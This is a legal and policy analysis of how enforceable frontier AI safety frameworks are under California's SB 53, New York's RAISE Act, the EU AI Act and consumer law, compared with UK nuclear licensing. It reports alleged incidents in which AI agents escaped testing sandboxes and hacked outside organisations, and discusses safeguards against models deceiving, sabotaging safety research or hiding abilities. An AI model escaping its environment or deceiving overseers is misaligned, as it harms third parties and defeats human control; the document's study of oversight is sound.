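The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, need a framework, and there are probably fewer than ten of them.

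The framework must address catastrophic risk, which roughly means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

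The main duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting and assessing thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
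- applying mitigations;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing all this internally;
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model getting round oversight.

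Nuclear licence conditions require "adequate" arrangements, but this section requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. A developer would break the law by leaving cybersecurity out of its framework, but apparently not by describing a feeble approach to it. The fourth item mentions the "adequacy of mitigations", but leaves the developer to review that itself. The California Legislature seems to have intended this. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it gave its aim as more transparency and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

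The duty to comply, however, is stricter than the usual nuclear formula. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's framework requires an outside firm to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and a safety committee to read the firm's report before release. The firm does the tests and finds nothing alarming, but the committee doesn't read the report until a week after the release.

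A nuclear licensee in this position could argue that one lapse doesn't mean it failed to "implement" its arrangements. The AI developer must also "comply with" its framework, which most naturally means following every step. It also can't argue that the committee's review went beyond what was adequate, because the law sets no standard of adequacy. A developer that writes an unnecessary safeguard into its framework must therefore follow it until the framework is changed.

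A developer can remove a commitment from its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could delete the committee's review on 28 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the new version and justification near the end of March. The Attorney General might argue that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, because the law requires a developer to comply with the same framework that it publishes. That seems the better reading, but the section's wording isn't conclusive. Even then, the company could publish the change and release the model on the same day.

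SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. If the company in the example falsely wrote that its committee had read the report before release, it could be liable for that statement as well as for the missed step.

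The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a press officer's honest mistake might be excused if they had checked with the committee's secretary. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception and doesn't mention intent or negligence, so liability for the missed step looks strict, as it does under a nuclear licence.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers. The section doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer skips the same check for five models, the Attorney General would presumably count five violations, but it is less clear how many to count if a monitoring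 system is switched off for five weeks.

Finding a violation is also hard, because SB 53 creates no inspectors. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a company skipped an internal check.

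Developers must report "critical safety incidents" too, but the definition is narrow, and nuclear licensees report far smaller events. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report its July 2026 incident, in which its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

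### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have breached it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the Act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

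The Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk information company. Another law firm, Davis Polk, summarises the Act as requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. "Adhere to" has the same effect as California's "comply with", so the late committee review would probably be a violation in New York as well.

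The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 went further and would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own documents allowed it. This ban was the nearest equivalent in either state to a nuclear licensee's general duties, but the final Act doesn't contain it.

Unlike California, New York has a regulator with the power to add detail to the law's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking and enforcement authority of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. The department, which has long supervised banks and insurers, could write rules that make vague frameworks harder to defend. It could also do very little, and companies are only now starting to prepare for the Act. Large developers will have to file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents within 72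 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

When Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, her office said the state's Attorney General could bring civil actions for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximums in the June bill were ten times as high.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", without requiring any developer to write a framework. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity.

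The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. A company that signs its safety and security chapter promises to write a Safety and Security Framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also review the framework at least once a year, checking whether it is adequate and whether the company is following it. ONR's inspectors check the same two things about a licensee's arrangements, but under the Code the company checks them first.

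Under Article 55, a provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with its duties. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Breaking the framework is therefore evidence of an infringement, not an infringement in itself. If the developer with the late committee review had signed the Code, the Commission could point out that the developer had broken its promise. The developer could reply that the outside tests had been thorough and that it had still assessed and mitigated the risk, as Article 55 requires, but it would have lost its easiest way of proving this. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that fully followed a weak framework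 could still infringe Article 55.

The EU's system looks more like the nuclear one than either American law does, because an official can judge the substance. But the Commission may fine a provider only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A developer that trained its staff, sent reminders and audited its committee might therefore have a defence under EU law that it wouldn't have under SB 53.

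The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access or gives the Commission misleading information.

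The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents got out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

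The companies have a serious legal argument. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider puts it on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this argument when it first reported the inquiry. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such a case, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

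The Commission has at least two possible answers. First, Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and the word "development" would mean little if the article ignored everything before release. Second, the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The second answer is weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to operate outside the laboratory. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

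If the companies are right, the EU has a large gap in its rules on internal use, where the danger may be greatest. SB 53 avoids this gap by expressly covering internal use, and nuclear site licensing avoids it by requiring a company to have a licence before it builds a reactor.

### The three laws beside a nuclear licence

The nuclear column describes the standard licence conditions in England and Wales. In the New York column, the rules on changes are based on California's Act, which New York's Act closely matches.

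| | Nuclear site licence | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to write | Written arrangements under most conditions | A framework on ten subjects | A framework similar to California's | None in the Act; signatories of the Code promise a framework |
| Test of adequacy | Yes, under the "adequate" conditions | None; the framework must only cover each subject | None in the Act, though the regulator can make rules | Yes, because Article 55 applies whatever the framework contains |
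| Duty to comply | "Implement"; stricter for operating instructions and maintenance | "Comply with" | "Adhere to" | Indirect: a breach of the framework is evidence of a breach of the Act |
| Control over changes | Free, unless ONR has approved the text | Free; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | As in California | Free; signatories must tell the AI Office |
| Inspection | ONR inspectors on site | None; summaries to a state office, and subpoenas | Disclosures to the Department of Financial Services | Document requests and evaluations of models |
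| Kind of liability | Criminal, apparently strict; individuals too | Civil, apparently strict; the company only | Civil; the company | Administrative fines for intent or negligence; the company |
| Maximum penalty | Unlimited fine; two years in prison for individuals | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million, as announced | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The biggest practical difference is probably inspection. ONR's inspectors can check a licensee's records on site, but California's Attorney General has to suspect a breach first and then ask the company for the evidence. That evidence may not exist, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to record each step of its framework.

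The table also doesn't cover permission to operate. A nuclear operator needs ONR's continuing consent, so it has reasons to comply apart from avoiding fines. None of the three AI laws requires a company to get a licence before training a model. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to remove a model from the European market, which applies only after the model has been released there.

### Suing a company for misleading the public

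An authority can also enforce a framework without an AI law. A company that tells the public it follows certain safety rules, but doesn't follow them, may have broken the ordinary law against deceptive business practices.

American regulators have used this method on privacy policies since the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has accused companies of deceiving customers by breaking policies that the companies had mostly written themselves. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking such an order. These orders are quite like ONR's improvement notices, which replace a duty that is open to argument with a definite one.

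The method covers blog posts, interviews and sales pages as well as the framework itself. Its weakness is that it depends on what the company told people: if the developer in the example had never published its rule about the committee, skipping the review would have deceived nobody. Courts also tend to treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk. EU consumer legislation explicitly separates firm commitments from aspirations. A company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and can be verified.

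California brought a major case of this kind on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models in secure environments with constant monitoring, but that it removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

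No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, and doesn't cite SB 53. That is a striking choice, given that the Attorney General is the only person who can seek penalties under SB 53 and that he accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. (SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice and so lets a plaintiff borrow breaches of other laws.)

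Bonta may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 because of the remedies. He wants a court order to stop the risky testing, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are capped at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations if a company misled many people. Another possible reason is that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were internal ones, outside its published framework. These explanations are inferences, since Bonta hasn't given his reasons.

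The nuisance claim resembles the general duties that ONR often chooses over licence conditions. It concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so OpenAI couldn't defeat it just by showing that it had followed its own rules. In both countries, officials have turned to a broader law after an accident, even though they had a law requiring the company to follow its own rules.

The case also shows how little an outside authority can learn without inspectors. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By his account, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

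Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court, asking it to stop further development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they challenge practices such as building systems that improve themselves or can escape their developers' control. They also quote the companies' leaders on how dangerous AI could be.

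The nonprofits' claim is nearly the opposite of one about broken promises. They argue that the companies' warnings are true and that a court should act on them, whereas Bonta argues that OpenAI made its testing sound safer than it was. The nonprofits' case looks harder to win, because they are asking one judge to halt the main work of an industry.

The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property, a condition California voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. This may not be a great obstacle, because the state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet the condition by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging.

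A narrower private suit might be more useful for enforcing frameworks. A group could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, relying on the duty in SB 53, for an order that a developer follow its published framework. SB 53's words "only by the Attorney General" apply to actions for the civil penalty, though the developer would argue that the act reserves all enforcement for the Attorney General. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit under the Unfair Competition Law that relied on a federal banking law, even though private parties could no longer enforce that law directly. No court appears to have decided whether a suit can rely on SB 53 in the same way.

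Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, mostly about harm to users. Eight filed separate suits under consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026, and some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida sued in June and in September asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards. If that is right, a pending consumer case has affected a developer's conduct more than any reported action under SB 53. Bot Mutiny also reports, citing Axios, that the FTC has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

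There is no public record of official action under SB 53. In February and again in September 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching the law. OpenAI responded to the first accusation by telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's objection to "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January. Overriding them would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

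Congress hasn't passed such a law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed by mid-November 2026, Barmann reports. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. The framework is voluntary, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, so it doesn't replace developers' duties under state law.

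The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI have both sued Colorado over its AI law (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That law is mainly about automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so a ruling against it wouldn't necessarily affect laws on safety frameworks. A challenge to SB 53 might rely on free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions. California would answer that describing safety tests is much more like an ordinary product disclosure, which seems right for most of the ten subjects.

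General consumer laws are less exposed to this, because they apply to every business and weren't written for AI. If Congress overrode SB 53, a suit like Bonta's might well survive, depending on the wording of the federal law.

### The position in the UK

The UK has no law that requires AI developers to write a safety framework or follow one. In July 2024 the government announced that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with the companies' agreement and cannot require them to take part. At a summit co-hosted by the UK in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily committed to publish frameworks.

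Consumer law could fill a little of the gap. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company for misleading consumers without going to court first. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, more than three times the EU's maximum percentage under the AI Act. But the authority would have to show that the misleading claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, such as whether to subscribe, and probably few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's rules on biological weapons.

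The general duties in the 1974 Act also apply to AI companies that employ people in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. In theory, a prosecutor could use section 3 against a company whose work there exposed the public to a real risk of injury, even if the company's framework allowed that work. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be much harder to prove that a model had put people at risk than to prove that a ladder had.

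## How enforceable AI developers' safety frameworks are as written

AI developers' published frameworks contain some promises that an outsider could check in minutes, mostly about publishing reports on time. The promises that matter most for safety usually depend on the company's own opinion of its models, safeguards or competitors. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped major commitments that way. Nuclear practice offers some remedies, of which giving inspectors access looks the easiest to copy and requiring official approval for changes looks the hardest.

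### Voluntary documents and legal ones

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". A footnote in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, says the company deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

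A developer that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary document can therefore argue that SB 53 doesn't cover that promise. California's Attorney General could reasonably answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's policy seems to fit that definition, whatever the company calls it. The developer would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. No court has decided the question.

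A nuclear licensee can less easily make this argument, because LC 24(1) applies to its operating instructions even if it classes them as "voluntary good practice".

### Eight promises compared

Five of the promises in this table come from Anthropic's policy. The others come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

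| Developer | Promise | When it applies | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Always | Anyone with a calendar |
| Anthropic | Publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days | Once Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Get an outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Anthropic's executives, its board or its trust |
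| Anthropic | Keep safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones | Now | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has "clear evidence" of a lead in highly capable models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment | A model reaches "High" capability | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
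| Google DeepMind | Protect models to "Security Level 2+" | A model reaches a set level of capability for misuse | Google DeepMind |
| xAI | Deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Before deployment | xAI, using its own test questions |

Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports is as easy to check as a maintenance interval. It published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as they stood on 15 July. The policy allows at most 30 days between those dates, and Anthropic used all 30, so publishing a day later would clearly have breached it.

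The 30-day deadline for analysing a risky internal model is much less demanding, because it runs only from when Anthropic itself determines that the model is significantly riskier. If Anthropic takes three months to decide that, it still hasn't missed the deadline. A nuclear maintenance schedule would be similarly weak if it required staff to test a pump within 30 days of concluding that the pump needed a test.

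The promise about weapons safeguards can be measured against a definite standard, Anthropic's first set of "Constitutional Classifiers", programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. That looks like a failure to maintain the protection. But in the policy, Anthropic also says that it will keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". At least for the months after the first report, the company could argue that it complied by disclosing the gap. By contrast, a nuclear licensee that reports its own breach has still committed it, though it may avoid prosecution.

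xAI's promise contains a number, so it is precise. It may also be weak, since somebody who wants help with a weapon can ask the question twenty times. As with the 90-day rule for reviewing alarms, the company could keep it perfectly and the public would still be in danger.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework is closer to "review alarms at intervals suited to their importance". The risk is of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the phrase doesn't specify how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, criticises the sections on safeguards for omitting any level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's standard is somewhat firmer because it starts from a security level defined by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders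 and well-resourced criminals or other groups outside government. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, describes the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the "adequacy" of each risk assessment. Nuclear licences use the same word, but in Anthropic's policy it describes a decision the company makes about itself. As an internal check, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create the risk.

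Anthropic has set more precise targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which binds it less. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the method with reward programmes it ran between April and September. The goal was clear and had a date and a test, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. But the scaling policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", so missing the date would probably not have broken the policy.

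### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An outsider could easily check only the announcement.

Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that the risk is contained. In that case, it promises to delay until its safety matches theirs. It does not promise to delay in the intermediate situation that most people would expect, where several companies are close together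 and at least one is careless, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a broader clause, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These clauses make a breach very hard to prove, because proof would require evidence of what the company believed about its rivals' secret plans. They also respond to a real problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A nuclear licensee doesn't face this problem in the same form, because every licensee in Britain is bound by nearly the same licence conditions.

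### What revisions have loosened and tightened

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had firm conditions for deployment. Either the model had to be far enough from the danger thresholds, or Anthropic had to have installed the required safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment.

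Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make the company more transparent and accountable. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy requires more reporting, but a prosecutor would much prefer the old text, because it is simple to allege that the safeguards were missing and the company carried on.

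A company can also make smaller changes to a rule it finds awkward. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, which may well have improved them. Anthropic (2026) still lists the missed deadline on its policy page, along with three other shortfalls that it thought posed minimal risk, and few companies volunteer such a list. But a nuclear licensee that missed a maintenance interval by three days would have breached LC 28(6). If ONR had approved the schedule, the licensee could not have doubled the interval without ONR's agreement.

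In May 2025 Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers one of its security standards had to stop, eight days before first applying that standard to a model. It said the threats in question didn't warrant protection against such people. That may be right, but an inspector would have wanted to look into the timing.

Other revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it added a requirement to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but the same revision narrowed staff access to the full report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

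OpenAI made the largest known change to its safety framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version allows the release of a High-capability model with sufficient safeguards. Experts disagreed about the change. Some praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while the AI Lab Watch review called the new framework clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate".

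### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity. It said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It cited the safety report published with the model, under which the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy. No official has publicly ruled on who was right.

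OpenAI's interpretation could be correct, since the safeguards make most sense for a model that can act alone. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the same report that relied on the clarification. OpenAI did nothing wrong if the report only explained what the framework already meant. If the report added a condition, however, OpenAI changed its framework, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework, with reasons for the change, within 30 days. To enforce that requirement, the Attorney General would have to prove that the original, ambiguous sentence did not already include the condition.

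A regulator that had read the framework beforehand could probably have prevented the argument. An ONR inspector would ask questions such as whether the safeguards depend on autonomy, and OpenAI could have answered that one in a sentence, months before it had a model to release.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company treats this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. An acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

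Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, which together make a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) said that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one set of figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version also said the true factor was plausibly above two. METR thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

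METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. So the criticism was that Anthropic had made a close call sound clear, rather than that it had hidden a known breach. It would be difficult to turn this into a legal case, because the policy's promise that Risk Reports will be "direct, candid, and informative" is hard to enforce, and 1.97 is below the threshold of two.

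The company's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal post by a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that this was not based on what it had observed from current models.

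Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors can bring large claims against a company that sells shares on the basis of a false prospectus, so securities law may have done more than any AI law to prompt this statement. This is an inference, but it fits how the wording changed between filings.

Relying on expectation is sensible for safety, because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produces it, and a company that waits until it observes a doubling may act too late. But relying on expectation makes enforcement harder. The filing doesn't specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and Anthropic has redacted its forecasts. Outsiders could not have proved in October that the company already expected a doubling, and they still cannot check whether it does.

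Anthropic had also revised the threshold twice that year. In April it clarified that the threshold referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. On 8 July, a week before the date covered by the August report, it excluded cases where AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. Its published reasons for both changes are plausible. A nuclear operator that wanted to redefine an approved limit when its readings were close to that limit would have to persuade ONR first.

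The consequences are less definite than the threshold. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. The policy sets no deadlines for this work, except in its rules on reviews and reports. It is also unclear whether the mandatory outside review now applies. That duty depends on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on the overall pace of progress and on future models.

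*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause went much further than anything the policy clearly required. This suggests that a company with a weakly worded framework can still act cautiously, but also that the public is relying on a choice the company can reverse.

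### How outside studies grade the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' frameworks without scoring them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, or to specify capability levels at which they would pause development.

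The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, a panel of outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower.

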